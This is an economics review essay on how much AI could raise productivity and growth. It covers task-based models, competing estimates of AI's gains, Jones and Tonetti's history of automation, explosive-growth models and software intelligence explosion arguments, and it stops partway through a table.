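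Skeptics think the gains may stay small. The economist Daron Acemoglu considered the tasks that current AI can do and found it "difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains", a view that Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, contrasts with Brynjolfsson's optimism. Soto and colleagues point out that a 10 percent improvement on one task does not necessarily make a firm 10 percent more productive if the delays are elsewhere. Another problem, raised in The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, is that some estimates assume workers put all the time they save to productive use.

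Mathematics is a poor guide to how soon other work will change. A mathematical problem comes fully stated, a computer can check the proof, and nobody else has to change how they work for the proof to be correct. Few paid jobs are like that. Mathematicians also make up a tiny part of the workforce, so even complete automation of their work would barely affect GDP until other people used the results.

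The optimists' explanation fits almost any data, because productivity should look normal now whether AI transforms the economy in 2040 or never does. A better test is whether industries that use AI heavily are pulling ahead in productivity. Soto and colleagues grouped industries by how exposed their work is to AI. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and information, but the differences between groups had been fairly consistent over time. A widening gap would be evidence of a real effect, though other trends in those industries could also cause it. Shallow use explains why the effect is small today, but we can't infer from it how large the effect will be when firms use AI heavily.

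### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

AI can do some of the work of adopting AI, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. Sevilla and Edelman argue that a firm without the software to connect AI to its work could have the AI write it. They also note that people already have ChatGPT on their phones, so an update can give them a new ability, and the app could notify them when it can do something that failed when they tried it before. They expect people to take up new abilities within a year or two, perhaps within months, and think a shortage of infrastructure is more likely to cause delay.

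This argument is convincing for some steps and weak for others. Soto and colleagues describe software integration as a large and often hidden cost, and AI can make it much cheaper. AI can also train employees and suggest better ways to organize their work. But managers still have to decide who is responsible when the AI makes a mistake, and regulators, customers and staff have to accept that decision. AI can draft a plan for a new hospital layout in minutes, but a hospital will probably not rebuild while its current building works.

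Rapid progress can even delay adoption. If a firm spends a year redesigning its work around the limits of one model, the next model may make the redesign obsolete, so it may be sensible to wait. So far, better models have quickly brought many new users, but executives in the 2026 surveys still describe light use. If AI could remove most of the obstacles to its own adoption, we would expect heavier use by now, at least in firms whose work is mostly done on computers.

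New companies could shorten the lag more than better tools for existing companies would. A company that starts with AI has no old system to replace and no staff to retrain. If it can offer the same legal or accounting service for much less, the pace of change depends on how fast customers switch. In the 1920s, manufacturers needed new factories to get the full benefit of electricity, and starting a software or consulting firm is much quicker than building a factory.

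AI will probably spread quickly through some kinds of work and slowly through others. Suppose half of a 20 percent gain comes from work on computers and spreads in 5 years, while the other half needs new buildings and machines and takes 40 years. AI would then add about 2 percentage points to annual growth for the first five years and about 0.2 points for the next 35. Someone watching the first five years could easily mistake the boost for the start of permanently faster growth.

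## How much output rises when only some tasks are automated

The 20 percent gain in that example was an assumption. To estimate the real gain from AI, economists divide the economy's work into tasks and calculate how much output rises when machines take over some of them. Their estimates range from less than 1 percent to more than 200 percent, mostly because they make different assumptions about how much work AI will change and how well doing more of one task can make up for a shortage of another.

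### Output as a combination of tasks

A restaurant meal takes cooking, serving, washing up and bookkeeping. A task model treats all output this way. Jones and Tonetti combine the tasks with the same CES function that economists use for goods:

Y = Z × [Σ aᵢYᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Yᵢ is how much of task i people and machines do, aᵢ is the task's importance, and Z covers anything that raises output without improving a particular task, such as better products. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, which makes the tasks complements. For example, a restaurant with ten times as many clean plates but no more food serves about as many meals as before.

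Within a single task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, since a clean plate is the same whether a person or a machine washed it. Firms use whichever is cheaper. If a dishwasher earns $20 an hour and cleans 100 plates an hour, each plate costs 20 cents. A restaurant will buy a machine once it costs less per plate than the worker, either because machines have improved or because wages have risen. Washing up then moves from labor to capital, and economists call this shift automation.

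### Adding up the savings

The simplest way to estimate the gain is to add up what firms save, as Acemoglu did in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). For every $100 of output, tasks that AI could affect account for $20, and using AI is profitable for 23 percent of those, or $4.60. Labor makes up 53.5 percent of that $4.60, about $2.46, and AI saves 27 percent of the labor cost. The total saving is 66 cents, so total factor productivity rises by 0.66 percent over ten years.

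Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got 6.8 percent. The inputs below come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. The last column shows Acemoglu's estimate with only that row's input changed to Aghion and Bunel's value.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's estimate with this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
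| Share of those tasks where AI pays off | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving in labor cost | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labor's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | |

The first two inputs together account for most of the tenfold difference, so these economists disagree mainly about how much work AI will change and much less about how much it helps where firms use it. Acemoglu estimates that AI will cut costs in less than 5 percent of the economy's work within a decade. That looks low now that firms employing about a third of American workers use AI, but most of those firms use it lightly, so the adoption figures don't rule out his estimate.

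Acemoglu's estimated gain is about 0.07 percentage points a year, too small to see in national statistics. Aghion and Bunel's is nearly 0.7 points, about the same as the increase Syverson (2026) considers, in which American productivity growth rises from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year and stays there. That would leave GDP per person 7 percent higher after a decade. Syverson calls it substantial but "hardly unprecedented", since productivity grew faster still in the computer boom of 1995 to 2004. So even the optimistic estimate amounts to something like that boom.

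Larger inputs give larger estimates. In 2026 Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three co-authors applied a similar formula to the six years to 2030, using three scenarios that the MIT Stone Center lists alongside the 2024 estimates. Over that period, TFP rises by 0.7 percent in the modest scenario, 3.1 percent in the substantial one and 13.4 percent, or about 2.1 points a year, in the extreme one. The extreme scenario assumes that AI affects half of all tasks, that firms use it in 60 percent of cases, and that each use cuts costs by more than half.

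The formula counts only savings on work that people already do. It leaves out new products, and any speedup in research.

### Why the sum fails for large changes

Adding up the savings from each task relies on Hulten's theorem, so it is accurate only for small changes. When tasks are complements, a task loses weight as it improves, as fast-improving sectors do. If a task gets worse, its weight grows, and each further loss does more damage. Baqaee and Farhi (2019) found that these shifts in weight reduce the benefit of good shocks and magnify the harm from bad ones. They estimated that the shifts almost tripled the impact of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

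If a group of tasks has a fixed weight of 1 percent of GDP, a tenfold improvement would raise output by 2.3 percent (1 percent times the natural logarithm of 10), and a tenfold decline would reduce it by the same amount. The table shows the CES function's results when no workers or machines move between tasks.

| σ | Output after a tenfold improvement | Output after a tenfold decline |
|---|---|---|
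| 1 | +2.3% | −2.3% |
| 0.5 | +0.9% | −8% |
| 0.3 | +0.4% | −39% |
| 0.2 | +0.3% | −68% |

The last row matches a result from Jones and Tonetti that Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, thinks every company should read before automating anything. Neely's example is the November 2026 failure of Delta's system for calculating aircraft weight and balance. The calculation is a tiny part of the cost of a flight, but without it Delta's crews had to use manual methods, and more than 1,000 flights were late.

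The 68 percent loss is only the immediate one. If workers could move at once into the failing tasks and do them as well as the people already there, output would fall by about 6 percent at the same σ. A firm whose staff have forgotten the old methods will be closer to the 68 percent loss for some time.

Adding up tasks one by one can also understate the gains. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps, in which AI can carry out several neighboring steps as a "chain". Suppose AI can do the first and third steps of a job but not the second. A person then has to take over for the second step and hand the work back. Once AI can also do the second step, both handovers disappear, so the firm saves more than the cost of that step. In their model, productivity gains therefore don't rise in a straight line with the quality of AI, and it can make sense to give AI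 a step that a person would do better.

### The limit when machines become infinitely productive

Jones and Tonetti ask how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Put those tasks in one group, Y₁, and all the others in a second group, Y₂. Leaving out Z, which doesn't change, the production function becomes

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ)

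In a competitive economy, each group's cost share equals its term on the right divided by the left side. If the first group's share is s, the second group's is 1 − s. Because σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the first term shrinks toward zero as Y₁ grows. (At σ = 0.5, for example, it is a₁/Y₁.) With infinite productivity only the second term remains. That term was a fraction 1 − s of the original total, so new output Y′ satisfies

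(Y′/Y)^((σ−1)/σ) = 1 − s

and therefore

Y′/Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Output rises by a finite amount, even though machines do part of the work at no cost. Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which they put at 2 percent of GDP, and to all cognitive work. To estimate the share for cognitive work, they start with labor's share of GDP, two thirds, and assume that half of it pays for work someone could do remotely on a computer.

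| Tasks with infinite productivity | Cost share | Gain at σ = 0.3 | Gain at σ = 0.5 | Gain at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| All cognitive work | one third | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti print 18 percent for cognitive work at σ = 0.3, but their formula gives 19 percent. Jones said in a May 2026 talk that infinite software would make us just 2 percent richer.

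If the cognitive gains arrived evenly over ten years, they would add about 1.8 points to annual growth at σ = 0.3 and 4.1 points at σ = 0.5. American growth would be roughly 4 or 6 percent a year for that decade and then return to its old rate. That would be the best decade in the modern record, but far short of explosive growth. At σ = 0.75 the same change would add about 13 points a year, so the conclusion depends heavily on σ.

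The formula also assumes that the amount of all other work stays fixed, as if people whose tasks AI takes over stopped working. A nurse who spends a third of the day on records and the rest visiting patients could make 50 percent more visits if AI did the records instantly, even if every visit still needed a record. The formula leaves out these extra visits.

We can add the missing effect by assuming that all the workers and capital the automated tasks had used move to the remaining tasks and are just as productive there. The remaining work then grows by a factor of 1/(1−s), which is 1.5 for cognitive work. The gain becomes 78 percent at σ = 0.3 and 125 percent at σ = 0.5, which adds about 6 and 8 percentage points to annual growth for a decade. This assumption is too generous, because many workers, such as accountants who became electricians, would be less productive in their new jobs. But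 most would find something useful to do, so the true gain at σ = 0.3 should be between 19 and 78 percent, before counting any new investment. For software, the extra effect is at most about 2 percent of output, and the gain stays small.

Another weakness of the software figure is that a cost share measures only what people buy today. Jones and Tonetti's 2 percent is close to the size of the publishing industry, which includes software companies and made up less than 1.7 percent of GDP in 2021. That industry mostly excludes programmers who work for banks and carmakers. Cheap software could also take over tasks that nobody now thinks of as software, and each would add its own cost share to s.

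Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to the assumption that a person or a machine does each task alone. People often work with AI on the same task, and then better AI makes them more productive at the work that limits output. Coey also expects firms to aim their research at bottleneck tasks, because that research is the most profitable. Either effect would make the gains larger than those in the table. Coey doesn't model how much larger, and admits that suggesting these extensions is far easier than carrying them out.

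Under this formula, the gain in output is limited even when very little is left for people to do. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up 95 percent of the economy's costs, output would rise 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3 and 20-fold at σ = 0.5. After that, growth would depend on how fast people got better at the remaining tasks.

### How much past growth came from automation

Weak links severely limit the gains from improving machines. Jones and Tonetti argue that machines still made Americans much richer because people kept giving them new tasks. Their evidence starts with data on American private business from 1950 to 2023. They divide productivity into a part that multiplies labor and a part that multiplies capital. The labor part grew by 2.3 percent a year, while the capital part fell by 1.0 percent a year, even though machines obviously improved over those seventy years.

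When machines take over a task, firms spread their machines over more tasks and their workers over fewer. If the tasks are complements, this makes capital look less productive and labor look more productive.

Jones and Tonetti then show that, when automation is gradual, TFP growth has only two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × gap

The baseline is how fast people improve at their tasks, plus changes in Z. The gap is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. Moving a task to a machine adds nothing by itself, because the firm switches when the machine and the worker cost the same. The benefit comes afterward, as the machine improves faster than the worker. With a gap of 3.6 points a year, the machine does the task at half the worker's cost after about 20 years.

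To measure the gap, Jones and Tonetti need to know how quickly machines have taken over tasks. No statistical agency records this, so they used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports. For each sector, it listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. It then estimated what fraction of each task machines did in each decade, and Jones and Tonetti averaged the answers. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. The share left to people fell from 67 to 19 percent, or by about 1.7 percent a year.

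At σ = 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks raises labor's measured productivity by 1.7/(1−σ), or about 2.4 percent a year. That is slightly more than the 2.3 percent in the data, so the baseline is about −0.1. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year, which is 1.3 points above the baseline, and machines must account for that difference. Dividing 1.3 by capital's average share of income, 0.35, gives a gap of between 3 and 4 points. Jones and Tonetti's unrounded figure is 3.6.

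This is a lower limit if the automated tasks used at least as much labor as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend that assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as complex mathematics, is often easy for machines, while walking and seeing are easy for people but hard for machines. Tasks that people do slowly take a lot of labor, so firms have good reason to automate them first. If the assumption is wrong, the gap could be smaller.

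The data already exclude the effect of more schooling, so a baseline near zero is less pessimistic about people than it may seem. Jones and Tonetti guess that a college graduate today would not be much better at writing essays without a computer than a graduate in 1950.

### What would have happened without new automation

Jones and Tonetti next suppose that machines had kept improving after 1950 but had not taken over any more tasks. The tasks machines already did would have become cheap and made up a shrinking share of spending, as in the Baumol effect. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of reaching 42 percent in 2023. TFP growth in private business would have been at least 87 percent lower, leaving about 0.2 percent a year.

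The table gives the results by sector, with automation frozen in 1950 for private business and farming and in 1987 for the other sectors. It also shows how much the results depend on σ and on ChatGPT's estimates.

| Sector | Gap at σ = 0.3, points a year | Gap if automation was half as fast | TFP growth lost, σ = 0.1 | TFP growth lost, σ = 0.3 | TFP growth lost, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
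| Private business | 3.6 | 0.1 | 57% | 87% | 134% |
| Farming | 3.2 | 0.7 | 22% | 28% | 39% |
| Computers | 9.5 | 2.0 | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| Motor vehicles | 5.5 | 1.4 | 48% | 57% | 74% |
| Retail | 8.5 | 2.2 | 37% | 50% | 73% |
| Software | 3.8 | −1.0 | 25% | 50% | 95% |

A loss above 100 percent means TFP would have fallen. The single industries lose less than private business mainly because the freeze starts 37 years later for most of them, so the loss has less time to build up. Farming loses less because capital's share of income there is much higher.

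The share of growth attributed to automation depends on how long we credit automation for a machine's later improvement. The share is zero at the moment a task switches from people to machines, but most of growth if we count the improvement over seven decades. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new firms. The answer is very little if Google counts as new only in its first year, and nearly everything if every firm founded since 1900 counts as new. Balsinde, in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk they gave in February 2026, puts automation's contribution at "around half".

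Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that the scenario in which automation is frozen is also unrealistic. It assumes that machines would have improved just as fast with no new tasks to take over, but inventors would probably have worked on something else. The 87 percent is better read as the share of growth that came through newly automated tasks than as an estimate of how much growth a ban on automation would have prevented.

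### How far to trust the automation estimates

The most worrying column in the table assumes slower automation. If machines took over tasks at half the rate that ChatGPT estimated, the gap for private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the evidence that machines improved faster than people nearly disappears. The gap for software becomes negative. Jones and Tonetti don't report how much a freeze would have reduced growth in that case.

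The error could easily be that large. Halving the rate lowers the share of tasks that machines did in 2023 from about 81 percent to 64 percent, and it's hard to see how anyone could be sure which is right. The estimate depends partly on how finely the list divides the work. Every task counts equally, so if the list splits machining into ten tasks and counts management as one, the automated share comes out too high. The list also leaves out work that didn't exist in 1950, such as repairing computers. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) adds that the data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

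In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results and warned that the numbers would change. Their January draft put the gap at 5 points or more and the loss from a freeze at essentially all TFP growth. Ten weeks later, they had revised these estimates to 3.6 points and 87 percent.

The paper was revised again and came out as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, *Past Automation and Future AI*, on November 23, 2026. Bayesian Investor, who read a draft in July, reports a σ of 0.2 instead of 0.3, which is also consistent with the 68 percent loss that Neely quotes. If nothing else changed, a σ of 0.2 would put the gap between 2.2 and 3.6 points, put the loss from a freeze between 57 and 87 percent, and cut the gain from infinitely productive cognitive work from 19 percent to about 11 percent.

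One of the economists, Jones, has been a paid employee of the AI company Anthropic since June 30, 2026, while on leave from Stanford, according to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Anthropic first contacted Jones after that article had reached proofs. The March results came out before then, and an AI company would hardly want to advertise small gains from automating cognitive work.

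The evidence that the productivity of American capital fell while that of labor rose is stronger than the evidence for why it happened. Alwyn Young found this pattern in 2025 with a different measure of output, and Jones and Tonetti confirmed it without using ChatGPT. They need the automation estimates only to work out how much of the pattern automation caused.

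## When automation makes growth accelerate

When machines take over a fixed set of tasks, output rises by a limited amount and growth then falls back to its old rate. Growth stays high or keeps rising only if the extra output helps produce still more output. That could happen if machines built more machines without being limited by a shortage of workers, or if they did the research that makes machines better. Today people take part in both kinds of work, so the number of people limits how fast either can go.

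### Machines that build machines

In Solow's growth model, each extra machine adds less than the one before, because a limited number of workers has to run all of them. If machines could do every task, an economy with twice as many machines would produce twice as much. Output would be proportional to capital:

Y = B × K

Here B is the output that a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year. People still invest a fraction s of output, and a fraction δ of the machines still wears out, so capital grows by sY − δK a year. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

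growth = sB − δ

Output per machine stays at B however many machines there are, so growth does not slow down as it does in Solow's model.

Jones and Tonetti assume that Americans invest 20 percent of output, that 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and that the capital stock is worth 2.5 years of output. If a fully automated economy started from the same numbers, B, its output per unit of capital, would be 1/2.5, or 0.4, and growth would be 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year. The United States already grows about that fast, with 2 percent growth per person and 1 percent population growth. Full automation at this B would not speed up growth, but investment alone could sustain it, whereas Solow's economy also needs better technology. Growth would speed up if machines became more productive or people invested more.

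| Output per dollar of machines (B) | Growth if people invest 20 percent of output | Growth if people invest 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 27% |
| 1.6 | 27% | 59% |

Doubling B more than triples growth at first, because wear and tear subtracts 5 percentage points either way. Doubling investment has the same effect, and the effect is permanent, whereas growth in Solow's model fell back to 2 percent.

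If B kept improving, the growth rate would keep rising. Suppose B doubled every 20 years, which would directly add about 3.5 percentage points to growth. With 20 percent of output invested, growth would be about 6.5 percent at the start, 14.5 percent after 20 years and 30 percent after 40.

Even a B of 0.4 assumes very productive machines. A million dollars of American capital, together with the workers who use it, now produces about $400,000 of output a year, and workers earn roughly two thirds of that. In the example, the machines produce the whole $400,000 by themselves. If they could produce only the third that now goes to owners of capital, B would be about 0.13, and investing 20 percent of output would not replace the machines that wore out. Replacing them would take a B of 0.25.

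Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculated how cheap AI workers would have to be for growth to pass 30 percent a year without technological progress. In their model, people invest in ordinary capital and in AI systems that each do the work of one person. Each system has to cost no more than about $15,000 if people invest 20 percent of output, or about $40,000 if they invest 40 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the actual cost by multiplying a rough figure for the human brain's computing, 10^15 operations a second, by the price of running AI chips. The result was also about $15,000, so growth that fast was just possible in the model at 2023 prices.

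That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the brain does 10^16 operations a second, the AI worker costs $150,000, and people would have to invest everything they produce. But Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of computing that halves every two and a half years, which would cut the cost 16-fold in a decade. They left out the cost of robot bodies, and they put a single spot-welding robot at around $100,000, so for physical work the price of robots matters more than the price of computing.

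Erdil and Besiroglu also raise an objection to their own model. A country that doubles its population and capital doubles its output, but nobody is richer. If AI workers are like extra people, their output may not make the existing people 10 or 100 times richer without new kinds of products. Erdil and Besiroglu think it can, up to a point, because in most countries giving everyone the living standard of the richest residents would multiply GDP many times without new technology. They still expect explosive growth to be much harder to reach if AI cannot speed up research.

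### Research that improves the machines

Better designs raise B. When people do the research, the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population for long, and each new idea takes more effort than the last. If machines do the research instead, research effort can grow as fast as output.

Erdil and Besiroglu write output as A × K^β, where A is technology. If β is 1, twice the capital produces twice the output. If machines cannot multiply some input, such as land, β is below 1. They show that growth accelerates whenever

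λ/(1−ϕ) + β > 1

where λ and ϕ come from the research equation. The first term is the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent. From the work of Bloom and colleagues, they put it at 0.32.

Suppose output doubles, and people keep investing the same shares of it in machines and research. Doubling research eventually raises A by 25 percent (2^0.32 is 1.25). Doubling capital doubles output again if β is 1. Together they multiply output by 2.5, so each doubling of output leads to more than another doubling. If β is 0.68, they multiply output by exactly 2 and growth stays constant. If β is lower, each round of growth is smaller than the one before.

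The dispute about how fast ideas get harder to find therefore matters less here than in an economy of human researchers. In corn and soybeans, where research productivity fell fastest, the first term would be only about 0.15, but growth would still accelerate if β were above 0.85. Whether growth accelerates depends more on β, and so on whether machines can multiply every input that production needs.

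If the condition holds, the equations make output infinite at a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats this date as physicists treat singularities in their equations, as a point before which the model must stop describing the real system. A model can still be useful if it fits well until output is thousands of times larger. Growth can also speed up forever without a singularity, as in the example where B doubles every 20 years and output is finite in every year.

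### When people still do some of the work

The equations so far assume that machines do everything. The standard treatment of partial automation is *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 chapter by Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. It begins with a model in which σ between tasks is 1. Long-run growth in that model is g/(1−α), where g is the rate of technological progress and α is the share of tasks that machines do. Raising α from one third to two thirds would double growth. But machines took over more and more work in the 20th century, while growth and capital's share of income stayed roughly stable.

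Aghion and colleagues then modeled tasks as complements, so that new automation raises capital's share of income while the falling cost of already automated tasks lowers it. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, output per person grows in the long run at a steady rate equal to that fraction divided by (1−σ). In their example, capital's share starts at zero and levels off at about a third, even as almost all tasks are automated. A century of automation is therefore compatible with steady growth, and the growth rate rises only if machines take over a larger fraction of the remaining tasks each year.

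The table shows how fast that would have to be at σ = 0.3. The last column starts from Jones and Tonetti's estimate that people did 19 percent of tasks in 2023.

| Long-run growth per person | Remaining tasks that machines must take over each year | Years until people do only 3 percent of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.4 percent | 130 |
| 10 percent | 7 percent | 26 |
| 30 percent | 21 percent | 9 |

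If machines can never do the last 3 percent of tasks, growth of 30 percent a year can last only about nine years. Output per person ends up about 14 times higher whichever row the economy follows. The pace of automation determines whether that gain takes about nine years or a century of ordinary growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu similarly argue that a limited gain could still look explosive. If machines did 90 percent of tasks at almost no cost and all workers moved to the other 10 percent, output would rise 100-fold at σ = 0.5. That is growth of nearly 60 percent a year if spread over 10 years, or about 17 percent a year over 30. They trust this argument less than their others. They estimated that the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, far short of unlimited machine labor.

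Research also consists of tasks, so bottlenecks can hold it back. A laboratory may have software that proposes a million drug candidates a day but still need people to run the trials. Aghion and colleagues found that such bottlenecks can prevent an explosion even when AI does much of the research.

Two recent papers describe how growth could explode anyway. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models AI that learns each task from data firms produce as they work. For example, a trucking company's driving data improves self-driving trucks, which then drive more and generate more data. Without new capital, the share of tasks left to people shrinks ever more slowly, because machines remain expensive for the rarest tasks. If people can also invest in more machines, output explodes at a finite date, even if the tasks are strong complements and each extra piece of data helps much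 less than the last. This happens because data does not wear out and every task can eventually be automated. If some tasks produced no usable data, they would limit growth as the last 3 percent does in the table.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study how progress in one field helps research in others. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips speed up software research. As a simplified example, suppose a 1 percent improvement in software leads to a further 0.6 percent improvement in software and a 0.5 percent improvement in chips, and the same holds with the two fields swapped. If neither field helped the other, successive gains in each would shrink from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, then 0.36 percent, and so on. Because they do help each other, a 1 percent gain in both leads to a further 1.1 percent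 in both, then 1.21 percent, and progress accelerates.

Davidson and colleagues derive a general condition of this kind for any number of linked sectors. They add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find, even if no single sector is strong enough alone. In their simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, a singularity follows within six years if AI does all software research and automates 5 percent of the work in other sectors. They report that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if machines take over tasks fast enough. That condition matters a great deal, because the rows in the table above differ in how fast machines take over tasks.

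### Two simulations of the American economy

Jones and Tonetti tried to ground such forecasts in the historical rate of automation. In their model, people spend fixed shares of output on new machines and on research. Research uses the same goods and services as the rest of the economy, so whatever automates production also automates research. New ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people, so firms find it profitable to hand more tasks to machines, which raises output and therefore spending on research. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel. They set σ at 0.3 and take λ = 1 and ϕ = −2 from Bloom and colleagues. The values of λ and ϕ imply that 1 percent more research eventually brings a third of a percent more ideas.

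They ran the model with two assumptions about how fast machines improve. In one, machines everywhere keep improving at the rate that private business has averaged since 1950. In the other, which they regard as an extreme case, machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
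| How much faster machines improve than people, points a year | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Φ, the strength of the feedback | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth at the start | 2.0 percent | 4.2 percent |
| Later growth | 2.5 percent by 2075 | 6.1 percent by 2030, 9.6 percent by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13 percent above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Φ measures how much a rise in output leads to further output. If output rises by 1 percent, people spend 1 percent more on research and machines, which eventually raises output per person by Φ percent. When Φ is below 1, the economy grows in the long run at a rate of Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth. When Φ is above 1, growth explodes even if the population is constant.

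With Φ at 0.95 and population growth of 1 percent, the long-run growth rate is 19 percent a year. The economy approaches that rate so slowly that growth is still only 2.5 percent in 2075, and the long-run rate hardly matters to anyone now alive.

The long-run growth rate is also very sensitive to the assumed values. Jones and Tonetti's shortcut for Φ is (people's own improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)) divided by total growth. If each year people improve by 0.5 percent, machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks and total growth is 3 percent, Φ is 0.98 and long-run growth is more than 40 percent. Changing σ to 0.2, the value in a later draft, lowers Φ to 0.88 and growth to 7 percent. Halving the automation rate instead, the error that would do the most damage to their historical results, lowers them to 0.57 and 1.3 percent. We therefore cannot tell from the historical data whether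 the American economy is on a path toward explosive growth in the distant future. The data do suggest that growth will not change much this century if machines keep taking over tasks at the old rate.

The computer case assumes that machines in every industry suddenly improve much faster, so growth starts at 4.2 percent, about twice the usual rate. American output per hour is still growing at close to its usual rate, so this jump has not happened yet, and the simulation's calendar dates are best read as years since the jump. If such a jump occurred, growth would approach 10 percent a little under 20 years later, and machines would need about 40 years to take over the last tasks. Even with a Φ of 2, weak links slow the explosion a great deal.

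### Why very different futures look alike for decades

Jones and Tonetti ran each simulation under three assumptions about how many tasks machines can eventually do. In the first, machines can never do 3 percent of tasks, perhaps including running a kindergarten class or caring for a patient with dementia. In the second, machines eventually do every task. In the third, the share of tasks left to people shrinks toward zero but never reaches it.

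The assumptions lead to different long-run outcomes. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year. If machines take over everything, growth explodes. But when machines improve as they do in private business, the three paths of income are indistinguishable for about 75 years.

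They look alike because whether machines can ever do the last tasks makes no difference until they have taken over the others. People now do about 19 percent of tasks. If machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, people's share would take about 110 years to fall to 3 percent, and somewhat less if automation speeds up. Until then, a task that machines will take over in 2150 and one that they will never take over have the same effect on output, because a person does both.

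Apart from the effect of the last tasks, growth also rises slowly because ideas are getting harder to find, so more research speeds up automation only gradually. At σ = 0.3, adding one percentage point to growth requires machines to take over about 2.4 percent of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1.7 percent.

This makes it hard to test long-run forecasts against GDP. Today's 2 percent growth is consistent with both an explosion in 2100 and stagnation. Capital's share of income is not a reliable early sign either, because in the in-between case it stays close to today's level while growth accelerates. The rate at which machines take over tasks would be more informative, but no statistical agency measures it.

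Governments can also decide which tasks are automated last. Erdil and Besiroglu note that a law requiring human supervision of AI in courtrooms or hospitals would create a bottleneck that technical progress could not remove. They doubt that such laws would hold back growth for decades, because the gains from breaking them would be so large. Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers took both abroad, and Parliament repealed the bans by the 1840s. The comparison is weaker for rules about who may perform surgery or sentence defendants, because court rulings can't be smuggled in from abroad and voters may want such rules for their own sake.

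### AI research that speeds up AI research

AI companies already use AI to write code and run experiments for the next generation of AI. If this feedback loop became strong enough, AI software would improve faster and faster even with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. It would need no new factories, so it could happen much sooner than the loops that involve the whole economy.

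The usual test is whether AI software has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If it has, doubling research effort more than doubles the quality of the software. Once AI does all the research, better software acts as more researchers, so each round of improvement is larger than the last. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used evidence from several areas of computer science, measured effort by the number of human researchers, and concluded that software has probably improved faster.

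This test treats research as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than the person who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work AI does per chip on the tasks it can do.

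Research tasks are complements in Tadepalli's model, with σ at 0.61, so AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks left to people limit progress. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks but has to spread the same chips over all of them. Efficiency and capability each have their own return, which is how many times they double when total research effort doubles once. Growth explodes only if both returns are above 1, and the smaller one determines the pace.

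| | Capability | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| What improves | The share of research tasks AI can do | Research done per chip |
| Estimated return | 3.45 | 1.07 |
| 95 percent interval | 0.60 to 8.22 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

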